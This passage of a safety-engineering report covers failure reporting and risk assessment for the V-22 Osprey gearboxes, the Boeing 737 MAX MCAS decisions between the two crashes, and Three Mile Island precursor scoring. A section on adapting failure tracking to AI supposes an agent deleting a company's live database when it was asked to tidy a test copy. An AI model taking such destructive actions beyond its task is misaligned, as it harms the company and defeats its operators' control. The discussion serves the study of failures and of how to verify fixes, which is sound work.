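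A joint programme office official told Air Force investigators that assessments in 2012, 2014 and 2020 had each identified a 1D risk. When asked whether the Air Force had accepted the risks from 2014 and 2020, the official replied, "Those risks were not processed." According to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the Navy's review dates the defect to 2006 and says nobody formally assessed or accepted the risk until March 2024. Engineers had clearly written several assessments before then, but the two accounts are compatible if "formally" means that an assessment had completed the approval process.

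### Forty-nine minutes

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey was flying south from mainland Japan on an exercise with eight people aboard. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2024) records that the crew received a "chip burn" advisory at 13:50, meaning that the detector had caught a piece of metal and burned it off with an electric current. A second advisory followed 23 seconds later, and a third about 12 minutes after that. At that point the instruction in the flight manual was to "land as soon as practical", which left the place and time to the pilot. A suitable airfield was about 10 miles away, but the pilot chose to continue across almost 300 nautical miles of open water.

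The crew received two more advisories, then at 14:21 a caution that the detector could not burn off a chip, which called for landing "as soon as possible". The pilot turned towards Yakushima airport, about 60 miles away, although a runway on another island was about 36 nautical miles away. Near the airport he agreed to wait while a civilian aircraft took off. Then the display showed that the chip detector had failed, and he told the crew he was less worried. According to The Air Current, the detector had stopped working because it was overloaded with metal. At about 14:40 the left gearbox broke up, the aircraft rolled over twice, and everyone aboard died.

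The crew lacked information that others had. The aircraft's monitoring system began recording unusual vibration five minutes before the first advisory, but ground staff could read the data only after a flight. The pilot had once seen about a hundred chip burns in 15 minutes from a single sliver of metal, which may have led him to discount them. Another airman told investigators that before the crash he had not expected chips to lead to the loss of a rotor so quickly. Aerossurance's *Deadly Delay* quotes the accident report as saying that the programme had not changed crew training on gearbox warnings after its assessments.

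The board named both the gearbox failure and the pilot's decisions as causes. It also found that the programme had substantially contributed to the accident by giving its safety assessments "insufficient treatment" and not communicating them adequately to the services. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, argues that the criticism of the crew relies on hindsight. The crew did have closer places to land, and the co-pilot hinted several times at his unease. But a hazard analysis that depends on pilots landing promptly needs a rule requiring them to do so, and the manual allowed the pilot to fly on.

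Investigators could not prove what started the crack, because the break-up had destroyed the evidence. A separate internal Air Force investigation, which Aerossurance also quotes, considered an inclusion the most likely cause. That investigation criticised the 2014 assessment for not adequately covering the high-speed gears, one of which failed in this crash.

An analyst triaging the crash would classify it as a known hazard whose control had failed, with a component missing from the list of causes. Bell's engineers had already written that if a gear of this general type broke in two, the results would be catastrophic because large pieces would jam its neighbours. Anyone who knew that analysis could have expected the sequence of crack, chips and break-up. NAVAIR's commander told Congress that the programme had never seen such a failure before, which is true of the particular gear, since the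 documented failures of similar gears had all been in the low-speed stage.

### The clutch and the backlog

The same delay occurred with another fault, in the clutch that connects the Osprey's engine to its gearbox. The clutch can slip and then suddenly re-engage, sending a surge of force through the drive system. This "hard clutch engagement" caused a fatal Marine Corps crash in June 2022. Task & Purpose notes that it played no part in the crash off Japan.

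NAVAIR began a comprehensive review of the aircraft in September 2023 and published it in December 2025. The Air Current reported that the review found the programme first saw a hard clutch engagement in 2010 and rated it 1D. The programme redesigned the clutch, ran tests, and updated its procedures and simulators. But it did not fully understand how the assembly failed, and the events continued until it began replacing the assembly after a fixed number of flight hours, a limit NAVAIR announced in February 2023. A FRACAS is supposed to prevent such recurrences, because a board that sees a failure recur after a fix should conclude that it has the wrong cause and reopen the report.

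The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the whole backlog in *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). By June 2025, the programme had closed 45 of the 79 risk assessments identified since 2010 and left 34 unresolved. According to Moldafsky's testimony to Congress, also titled *Osprey Aircraft* (2026), 19 of the 34 were "open", meaning the programme had identified the risk but had not yet analysed it or responded with a fix or a new procedure. The programme was monitoring the other 15 for trends, including six, such as bird strikes, that apply to military flying in general. Excluding those six, the median age of the unresolved assessments was about nine years, and 17 of the 28 were between 6 and 14 years old.

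NAVAIR's own review found that the programme often identified risks without working to close them. An entry's age alone does not prove neglect, because a programme can reasonably keep an entry open while it watches a risk it has already reduced. But the review counted 12 unresolved 1D risks, more than for any other Navy aircraft, and six of them had already led to 74 events in flight, three of them catastrophic. According to Defense One (2025), the review also found that seven of 12 Class A mishaps, the most serious category of accident, had involved part failures already in the programme's risk database.

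GAO also found that the programme office excluded overstretched maintenance staff and inexperienced aircrew from its analysis, although Osprey units had named both among their top safety concerns. The office considered them out of scope because the services control staffing and training. Yet its own estimate for the gearbox depended on what aircrew would do after a warning. The services also shared information poorly, holding no joint conference on Osprey knowledge and emergency procedures from 2020 until May 2025.

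### What the programme replied and changed

NAVAIR grounded the fleet from December 2023 to March 2024 and then let it return under restrictions. Air Force crews must now land as soon as practical after the first chip burn and as soon as possible after the second, and must stay within 30 minutes of a landing place. The 2014 assessment should have produced requirements like these. They reduced operational freedom somewhat but required no new hardware.

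They also rely on chips appearing. In November 2024 a gear failed on another Air Force Osprey in New Mexico shortly before touchdown. The crew landed safely, but the failure caused about $2.8 million in damage. Air Force Special Operations Command's *AFSOC releases CV-22B Accident Investigation Board report* confirms that an inclusion caused the failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Impurities in Metal Gear Led to CV-22 Mishap; Crew Actions Mitigated Damage* adds that the crew had no chip warning, and that a risk assessment in January 2024 had already described a way for gears to fail without one. The programme briefly stopped flights again. It then found that most inclusion failures had occurred early in a gear's life, and put extra restrictions on aircraft with newer gears.

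An earlier near miss involved the same type of gear. After a fire at Bell's factory in 2020, staff took a gearbox apart and repeated a test it had already passed. This time a gear failed. "It is by happenstance that this gear was not installed on aircraft," the programme's engineers later wrote, as quoted by Aerossurance. A FRACAS should treat that result as seriously as a failure in flight, because only an unrelated fire kept the gear from entering service.

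The permanent fix is to make the gears from steel melted three times instead of twice, which removes more impurities. A December 2024 assessment estimated that this would cut inclusion failures by 85%. The Air Current reported an estimated rate of up to seven catastrophic failures per million flight hours, so an 85% cut would leave about one per million, still on the border of 1D. The programme expected the first full sets of new gears in January 2026. Replacing the old gears across the fleet will take until 2033, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025), while Defense One gives 2034 for the complete gearbox fix. Bell's engineers noted in 2014 that better vibration monitoring might catch a slowly growing crack. In December 2025, the programme was just starting to install sensors to monitor gearbox vibration.

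The programme defends its record. NAVAIR (2025) said the review had reaffirmed the aircraft's airworthiness under the current controls, and that the services were carrying out the review's 32 recommendations. The V-22 Joint Program Office's *V-22 Osprey and the 2026 Marine Aviation Plan* (2026) reports that the office has eliminated 29 catastrophic risks since 2006 and completed 176 safety-related hardware changes. These figures are hard to compare with the backlog because they do not show how long each repair took or how GAO would have counted it. They do suggest that the programme could close risks when a fix was available and funded.

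NAVAIR's review recommended a "closed loop" process for continually identifying risks, informing users, putting interim measures in place and working towards a permanent fix. MIL-STD-882E already required much of this. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, which cover oversight, information sharing and maintenance, but GAO still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

### Measuring whether repairs work

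Engineers often use a reliability-growth model to judge whether a programme of repairs is succeeding. The standard version is

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta},$$

where $N(t)$ is the expected number of failures after $t$ hours of use and $\lambda$ sets the scale. If $\beta$ is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If it is below 1 they are becoming rarer, and if it is above 1 they are becoming more frequent. The failure rate at time $t$ is the slope of the curve, $\beta N(t)/t$.

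Suppose a fleet has 10 gearbox failures in its first 100,000 flight hours and 20 by 400,000 hours. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(20/10)}{\ln(400{,}000/100{,}000)} = 0.5.$$

At the original rate, the fleet would have had 40 failures by then. Its average over the whole period is 5 per 100,000 hours, but the current rate is 2.5 per 100,000 because most of the failures came early.

The Osprey's serious accident rate rose instead. According to Moldafsky, the Marine Corps averaged 8.58 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and 13.93 in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The Air Force's average rose from 50.58 to 88.74 over the same periods. If each service flew the same number of hours every year, and the count starts in 2015, these figures imply a $\beta$ of about 1.5 for the Marines and 1.6 for the Air Force. Both estimates are rough because the two services had only 18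 serious accidents between them in 2023 and 2024. They also provide little information about gearboxes, because human errors in operating the aircraft made up over half of all the causes that investigators had assigned to serious Osprey accidents.

A low $\beta$ can also mislead, because the model counts a stuck valve and a shattered gearbox as one failure each. A programme could lower $\beta$ by fixing minor faults while a lethal one remained. A count of crashes cannot show whether the new steel works either. Demonstrating a catastrophic failure rate below one per million hours would take about 3 million flight hours without such a failure, and the fleet had flown only about 800,000 by the end of 2024. The programme therefore has to learn from cracked gears and chip warnings, much as nuclear regulators score precursors to a reactor accident.

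### Adapting FRACAS to AI

Pan and colleagues propose using the same closed process for AI systems, including agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software). Each failure record would include the model version, the documents the system could consult, its tools and its rules for keeping memory. The operator would also record the failure's severity, the corrective action and the system's exposure, measured in hours of work or tool calls. Repairs would include retraining the model, narrowing its permissions, isolating it more strictly and making its deletions reversible.

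To find out whether a repair worked, analysts would treat the version as a covariate, a variable whose effect on the failure rate they estimate from the data. A common form of such a model is

$$r(t) = r_0(t)\,e^{\gamma x},$$

where $r_0(t)$ is the failure rate of the old version and $x$ is 0 before the repair and 1 after it. If $\gamma$ comes out at −0.7, the repair has roughly halved the rate.

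An agent asked to tidy up a test copy of a company's database might delete the live one instead. If the company then blocks the agent from deleting anything outside the test area and retrains the model in the same release, $\gamma$ measures only the combined effect of the two changes. The company can check the block directly by attempting a forbidden deletion, and the block should still work with a new model if it sits in software that the agent cannot alter. Retraining is harder to verify. It makes the deletion less likely without ruling it out, and unlike replacing a cracked gear, which leaves the other gears unchanged, it may alter behaviour that had nothing to do with the failure.

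Evidence no longer applies when the configuration changes, as with the hospital's drafts, so Pan and colleagues propose that the operator record each change and retest whatever it could affect. An aircraft with a redesigned clutch also needs retesting, but the Osprey's clutch changes came years apart, while an AI product may change every month. Analysts can pool data from several versions to get enough, but they must then assume that the updates made no difference, which is often what they wanted to test.

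Some AI systems may eventually modify themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change such a system keeps as a repair to a numbered version, with independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after it. A person would have to confirm any consequential change.

Most of this is untested on agents in real use. The paper's three demonstrations cover self-driving cars in testing, an image classifier under deliberate attack, and simulated faults in a car's perception software. None involves an agent's tools, memory or permissions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that no public collection of field data yet links agent failures to exposure, version and repair, so nobody can estimate $\gamma$ for a retrained agent or a narrower permission. Existing experiments mostly use simulated tasks or faults that the researchers inserted. The paper also says little about who should accept a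 risk that nobody can yet repair. On the Osprey, nobody made that decision for about a decade.

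## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, reacted within days, unlike on the Osprey, where risk assessments went years without a decision. The FAA identified the software involved, ordered airlines to prepare their pilots for it, and calculated the remaining risk. It then let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 the same software helped bring down a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

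### What Boeing had assumed

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is already high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which counteracts this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing slides in a House Transportation Committee hearing record (2020) describe how it worked. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. If the angle still read high five seconds after the pilot's last correction, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

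Aviation regulators grade failures by their effect. A "major" failure condition may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must occur less than once in a billion flight hours and must not result from a single fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, which made it permissible to use a single sensor. The rating depended on pilots recognising the problem and stopping the stabiliser within seconds, and FAA guidance allowed four seconds for them to react.

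Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In late 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) identified at least six internal Boeing documents that mentioned the episode, but Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The programme's former chief engineer told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. His statement did not address the test result, because the trained pilot in the simulator had tried to intervene and failed.

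Boeing then made MCAS stronger during flight testing and extended it to slower flight. According to AIN (2020), the company submitted no certification documents on the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its hazard table still described the earlier, weaker version. Its engineers had identified a false reading from one sensor but had not analysed it in their failure assessment, and they had judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing maintained that none of this broke any rule.

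### How a near miss reaches the regulator

The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the evening before it crashed. Mechanics had just fitted a repaired sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, and on a flight from Bali to Jakarta MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's log entry mentioned instrument readings that disagreed but left out the continuous stall warning and the use of the switches. Mechanics dealt with the symptoms he had listed, and another crew took off in the aircraft the next morning.

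Reporting laws are meant to catch near misses of this kind. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and certain others to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organisation finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the original report and should normally finish the analysis within three months. Anyone can report other concerns voluntarily. The regulation also restricts punishment of people who report honest mistakes, because staff who fear for their jobs will leave things out.

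Even a report filed on time under these rules could have arrived too late to save flight 610. The aircraft's log was a faster way to report the problem, and a complete entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

The European rule 21.A.3A requires the company that holds the approval for a design to collect and analyse reports about its products, tell the regulator within 72 hours of identifying a possible unsafe condition, and investigate the cause. The US equivalent, 14 CFR 21.3, requires a report within 24 hours after the company determines that a listed failure occurred, such as a flight-control malfunction that interferes with normal control of the aircraft. Both deadlines run from the company's own finding, so a company that is slow to recognise a problem has longer to report it.

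Regulators make a correction compulsory by issuing an airworthiness directive. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. Airlines may not then fly an affected aircraft unless they comply with the directive.

### The emergency directive

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the directive warned that false sensor readings could cause repeated nose-down commands and ultimately a crash. It required airlines to add instructions for stopping a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. Neither the directive nor the manuals mentioned MCAS by name, so many pilots first learned of the system when Boeing wrote to airlines a few days later.

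On 6 November, Boeing's internal safety board classed the problem as a safety issue under "other", a catch-all for anything a board member considers a safety concern. On 15 November, the board moved it to the "airplane safety" category because it now thought that a wrong crew response could cause the loss of an aircraft more often than once in a billion flights. The entry was still titled "Erroneous AoA (Angle of Attack) Data Results in High Crew Workload".

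In triage terms, the crash showed that a known hazard was more severe than estimated and that a control had failed. The control was the pilot, and the FAA tried to repair it by giving pilots better instructions in the directive. FAA administrator Stephen Dickson, who took office in 2019, later told the House committee that when the agency issued the directive, it had already determined that MCAS needed a permanent design change. The agency still had to decide whether the aircraft could fly safely enough until that change was made.

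### The FAA's calculation, factor by factor

The FAA answers such questions with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). A later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the basic formula for the number of deaths to expect if nobody corrects a fault:

$$R = F \times U \times T \times \Sigma \times CP \times FIR \times EO.$$

The first four factors give the number of times the fault will occur, and the fifth gives the share of those occurrences that end in a crash. The last two convert the number of crashes into a number of deaths. When a design error is present in every aircraft, as with MCAS, the handbook tells the engineer to count the event that triggers the error, which here is a sensor falsely reading high.

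The FAA completed its analysis on 3 December 2018. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet. The House committee published several of the inputs. The others in the table were calculated backwards from the result, assuming each aircraft flies 10 hours a day.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
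|---|---|---|
| F | False high readings per flight hour | About 2.9 per million (implied) |
| U | Flight hours per aircraft per day | 10 (assumed) |
| T | Period | 30 years, or 10,950 days |
| Σ | Number of aircraft | 4,800 |
| CP | Chance that the crew fails to respond correctly | 0.01 |
| FIR | Deaths per person aboard, including people on the ground | 1.05 |
| EO | People aboard | About 180 (implied) |

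Multiplying the first five factors gives the number of crashes:

$$2.93 \times 10^{-6} \times 10 \times 10{,}950 \times 4{,}800 \times 0.01 \approx 15.4.$$

The same figures give about 1,540 false activations in 30 years, or roughly one a week, before accounting for the crew's response. The FAA was therefore assuming that a crew would face this emergency almost every week, and that 99 crews in 100 would handle it. Even so, the predicted number of accidents was about 770 times the FAA's guideline of 0.02, above which it considers a directive.

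### Why the estimate allowed the aircraft to fly

At a hearing in December 2019, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that the FAA had "rolled the dice" by leaving the MAX in service after projecting 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA uses the lifetime figure to decide whether a fault needs correcting at all, and it never proposed to accept 15 crashes. To decide whether aircraft can fly in the meantime, it makes a second calculation that covers only the period until the repair and the aircraft in service during it. FlightGlobal (2019) reported that Dickson told CNBC the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix.

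In its worksheet, the FAA put the second figure at 2.01 deaths, against a guideline of 3. At about 190 deaths per crash, that is roughly a 1% chance of a crash before the repair. On its review board form, the agency therefore described the risk as low enough for flights to continue until airlines installed the new software, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing did its own TARAM analysis, using a fleet of 560 aircraft, and told FlightGlobal that its results were consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

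Both FAA figures are directly proportional to the assumed share of crews who fail, so they are easy to recalculate.

| Crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Deaths expected before the repair | Chance of a crash before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2 | 1% |
| 1.5 in 100 | 23 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 10 in 100 | 154 | 20 | 10% |
| 50 in 100 | 770 | 101 | 41% |

The guideline is breached at 1.5 failures in 100, so the decision depended on a difference of half a percentage point in how often pilots would fail in an emergency that almost none of them had practised. Nobody had data that precise. By the rule applied earlier to the hospital's clean drafts, about 200 crews in a row would have had to succeed in a simulator to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate was below 1.5%.

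The little evidence available suggested that more than 1 crew in 100 would fail. Two Lion Air crews had met the fault, and one had lost the aircraft. If only 1 crew in 100 failed, the chance of at least one loss in two encounters would be about 2%. The comparison is imperfect because neither crew had seen the directive, and the FAA could reasonably expect its instructions to help. The 2012 simulator test would have been useful, but the committee found no sign that Boeing had shared it.

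The sensor fault also made the crew's task harder. Boeing's slides list the fault's other possible effects, including a shaking control column, heavier controls and a warning that the airspeed readings disagree. As in the hospital example, the two failures were not independent. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) notes that overlooking such a dependency usually understates the risk. Pilots' success rate with a runaway stabiliser alone is therefore a poor guide to their success rate when all these effects occur at once.

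The later draft of the handbook recommends recalculating with high and low values when an input rests on judgement, particularly if the input concerns human reliability, the outcome is severe, or the result exceeds two-thirds of the guideline. The MAX analysis met all of these conditions. The FAA also warns its engineers against deliberately pessimistic inputs, which could divert limited staff from worse problems. That concern is fair, but a range of results would have shown the board how little room for error it had, without exaggerating the risk.

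### The arguments for waiting

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision by arguing that pilots are part of the system and that every cockpit relies on them to do certain things. Boeing representatives told American Airlines pilots much the same in November 2018. The argument has some force, since no airliner is designed to fly without pilots and they routinely deal with engine failures. But pilots regularly practise engine failures in simulators, whereas Boeing had kept MCAS out of their manuals.

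Dickson's explanations were less consistent. At the hearing he said that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made its analysis. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known after the accident that a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down. The official investigation took a year, but the FAA did not need the final report to understand that sequence.

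The FAA would not tell the committee which of its leaders had seen the analysis. Bahrami said he did not know its details. In February 2019 he briefed DeFazio and another committee leader on the crash. The FAA described it to them as a "one-off", which is hard to reconcile with the worksheet's projection of a crash every two years.

Exposure to the hazard grew between the crashes as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. In January 2019 the company told the FAA that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety or the skills pilots needed, and proposed training pilots on the revised system through reading alone. On 1 March the head of the FAA's pilot-training board agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that reading would be enough.

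The committee's Democratic staff called the assumption about pilots a gross overestimate. In a statement carried by AJOT, its senior Republicans stressed that the FAA had followed the certification process in place at the time, but they too wanted the FAA and Boeing to re-evaluate their assumptions.

### The second crash and the wait for proof

The Ethiopian crew knew the directive's procedure and used the cutout switches when they faced the same false reading. But the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still near take-off power, and the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed.

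By 12 March, authorities in China, Britain, France, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA said that evening that it had found no systemic performance problem and no basis for grounding the aircraft. According to Airlinerwatch (2023), the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had recommended grounding because the crashes looked alike, while senior officials chose to wait for detailed flight data. One engineer had drafted an analysis that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's standard, but it never reached managers for review because the flight data was missing.

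In 2019, however, the FAA told FlightGlobal that a TARAM completed on 12 March had supported the grounding. If that TARAM was the engineer's draft, the two accounts conflict over whether it was finished.

On 13 March Boeing showed the FAA that the flight paths of the two aircraft were similar. Investigators had also recovered a part from the wreckage that showed the wing flaps were up, and MCAS operates only with the flaps up. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

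The FAA had been waiting for proof that the crashes shared a cause, although its own December figures gave it reason not to wait. If 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance of a second MCAS crash before the repair was about 1%. If half of them fail, it was 41%. Someone who had considered these two failure rates equally likely should have favoured the higher one by about 39 to 1 after a second such crash. The agency did not yet know for certain that MCAS was involved, but even a moderate suspicion should have counted heavily against the 1-in-100 estimate, which had never had much support.

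### What changed in the aircraft and the rules

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower the pilot's control column. The new directive (FAA, 2022) also requires new display software, revised crew procedures, changes to the wiring that controls the stabiliser, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors, and a check flight for each aircraft. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board reviewing the redesign accepted an integrated safety assessment, which traces a fault's effects through all the connected systems and the crew. Such an assessment is the right place to examine how a pilot will respond when one bad sensor sets off MCAS and several alarms together.

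The Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. The tests were supposed to replace the earlier assumption about reaction times with independent measurements, so coaching the pilots would have defeated the purpose.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directed the FAA to require an assessment of every significant change to an existing airliner design. The assessment must cover the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must update it after making another significant change. This rule would have applied when Boeing strengthened MCAS during flight tests.

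In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on system safety assessments. The rule now explicitly requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, a principle that had previously rested largely on guidance. It also sets stricter requirements for faults that can stay hidden until something else fails. The new wording would not have been enough to stop the original MCAS, because the single-failure requirement depends on the manufacturer classifying severity correctly, and Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as major rather than catastrophic. In another rule that year, the FAA required large aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, which include checking whether risk controls work as intended in service.

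A later inspector general's report, summarised by HSToday, recommended that the FAA update the data in the TARAM handbook (using international data where appropriate), review its numerical guidelines, and formally train both the engineers who do the calculations and the managers who check them. It also recommended writing integrated safety assessments into the rules or guidance for future airliners. The National Academies review of TARAM, which Congress had required, criticised the use of subjective judgement where data should have been used. Better data would improve estimates of sensor failure rates, but it would help less in predicting how pilots respond to a new kind of emergency, which has to be tested in simulators.

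### Continuous safety assessment for machine learning

MCAS contained no machine learning. It followed rules that engineers had written, and they could trace exactly why it pushed the nose down. A machine learning system is harder to check in this way, and its accuracy can fall in conditions that were rare in its training data.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened for comment Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out specifications and guidance for making AI in aviation trustworthy. The applicant would have to plan how the system will collect data in service for a continuous safety assessment. EASA had developed the idea in a 2024 concept paper. Before approval, the applicant chooses what to measure, the target values, the thresholds for action and how often to evaluate the results. It then uses the recorded data to check whether its design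 assumptions still hold, and corrects any shortfall.

Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera system that finds the runway, and assumes that it will fail to detect the runway on no more than one in 10,000 approaches. Pilots who can see the runway may never report a failure, so a regulator relying on occurrence reports would hear of very few. The system could instead record its output on every approach and compare it with the aircraft's known position. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making five landings a day, would complete 30,000 approaches in 60 days. If the system detected the runway every time, that would be enough to support the assumption with 95% confidence. The manufacturer should also separate the results by weather and airport, because a good average could hide poor performance on snow-covered runways.

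The recordings should also include how the pilots respond. If the safety case assumes that they take over within four seconds of a miss, the manufacturer can measure how long they actually take and revise the hazard analysis if many need ten seconds. These measurements matter most for catastrophic failures, which are meant to be so rare that nobody can confirm their rate by counting crashes.

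## Three Mile Island and the scoring of precursor events

There are also too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their rate by counting them, so nuclear regulators study precursors, which are events in the field that include some steps of a known or possible accident sequence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began studying them systematically after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Another reactor had gone through the opening steps of that accident 18 months earlier.

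### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was about six months old and running at 9% power. A false signal closed a valve that fed water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor's cooling water heated and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. According to the NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, the relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open.

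Emergency pumps could replace the escaping water, but the operators interrupted them because a gauge showed too much water. The gauge measured the level in the pressuriser, a tank with steam in its upper part that controls the pressure of the cooling circuit. A full pressuriser normally means a full circuit. Here the leak was at the top of the tank, and as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit boiled and pushed more water into the tank. The gauge therefore read full while the circuit was losing water. After about 25 minutes the operators realised that the relief valve was open, and they closed a second valve in the same line. The fuel was undamaged, partly because the reactor was new and had been running at low power, so it produced little heat after it shut down.

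On 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island as at Davis-Besse, again after a loss of feedwater. This time the reactor was near full power. The operators again saw a high water level and cut back the emergency pumps. A light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. They took more than two hours to isolate the leak, and about half the core melted. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events began almost identically.

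### Why the lesson did not arrive

After the 1977 event, Davis-Besse installed a relay that had been missing from the valve's control circuit, monitored the system that had sent the false signal, and planned extra alarms. The NRC lists no corrective action for the operators' decision to stop the pumps. The repairs made the same fault less likely at Davis-Besse but did not help crews at other plants whose valves stuck for another reason.

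Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, saw the wider problem. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, traced their memos in its 1979 report. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly proposed clearer instructions to operators. The only reply he received disagreed with him. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's emergency cooling analysis, warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He proposed a rule for when operators could safely stop the pumps. A colleague worried that leaving the pumps on might overfill the system, and in August he asked another manager to settle the question. That manager had not done so by the time of the accident, so the company's customers never received the new instructions.

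Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had also shown in an analysis that the pressuriser level could mislead operators during a small leak. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, raised concerns about Davis-Besse with two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. In triage terms, the 1977 event had exposed a failed control, because the operators' training led them to make the leak worse. Several people understood this, but none had both the authority and the duty to change the instructions at every similar plant.

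### An accident missing from the risk model

WASH-1400, the industry's main risk study, was a 1975 report that used event trees. An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

A congressman later asked what probability this method would have given the 1977 event. Three fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), which advises the NRC, found that the existing trees produced meaningless results. WASH-1400 had modelled a Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor. In a Babcock & Wilcox plant, the relief valve opened whenever the main feedwater failed, even if the backup supply worked, so it had many more chances to stick open.

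The fellows drew a new tree. They assumed three losses of feedwater per reactor each year, and that the valve would stick 3 times in 100. Operators had already shut off the relief line about half the time. WASH-1400 suggested that a person under severe stress would make an error such as stopping the pumps with a probability of about 0.3, and the fellows used 0.5 for failing to notice the open valve. They cubed both figures on the assumption that three people would all have to make the mistake:

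$$3 \times 0.03 \times 0.5 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.5^3 \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-4}\ \text{per reactor-year}.$$

With nine such reactors in operation, that is about one accident in 730 years. But three people looking at the same misleading gauge do not make independent errors. If they all succeed or fail together, the probabilities are no longer cubed and the estimate becomes one accident in about 16 years. Even that may be optimistic because, as the fellows noted, the procedure itself called for operators to interrupt the pumps when the level was high. The French utility Électricité de France also found that its estimate for the accident rose from about 3 in 10 million to as much as 6 in 1,000 when it treated the events as linked by operator errors.

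### How the NRC scores an event

A 1978 review of WASH-1400 recommended analysing precursors with that study's methods, and after the accident the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the programme works.

Plant operators must by law report certain events to the NRC. Idaho National Laboratory compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of an emergency cooling system, and screens out about 85%. NRC analysts examine the rest. If a simple calculation cannot rule an event out, they use a computer model of the plant where it happened, with event trees and failure rates for the plant's equipment and operators.

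The analysts enter the observed failures in the model as having happened. Equipment that worked on the day keeps its usual chance of failure, since it might not have worked. The model then calculates how likely core damage was from that position. When something has upset the running of the plant, such as an emergency shutdown, the result is a conditional core damage probability. When equipment was merely broken or degraded, the analysts calculate the increase in risk while it was in that state:

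$$\Delta P = P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{observed failures}) - P(\text{core damage} \mid \text{normal condition}).$$

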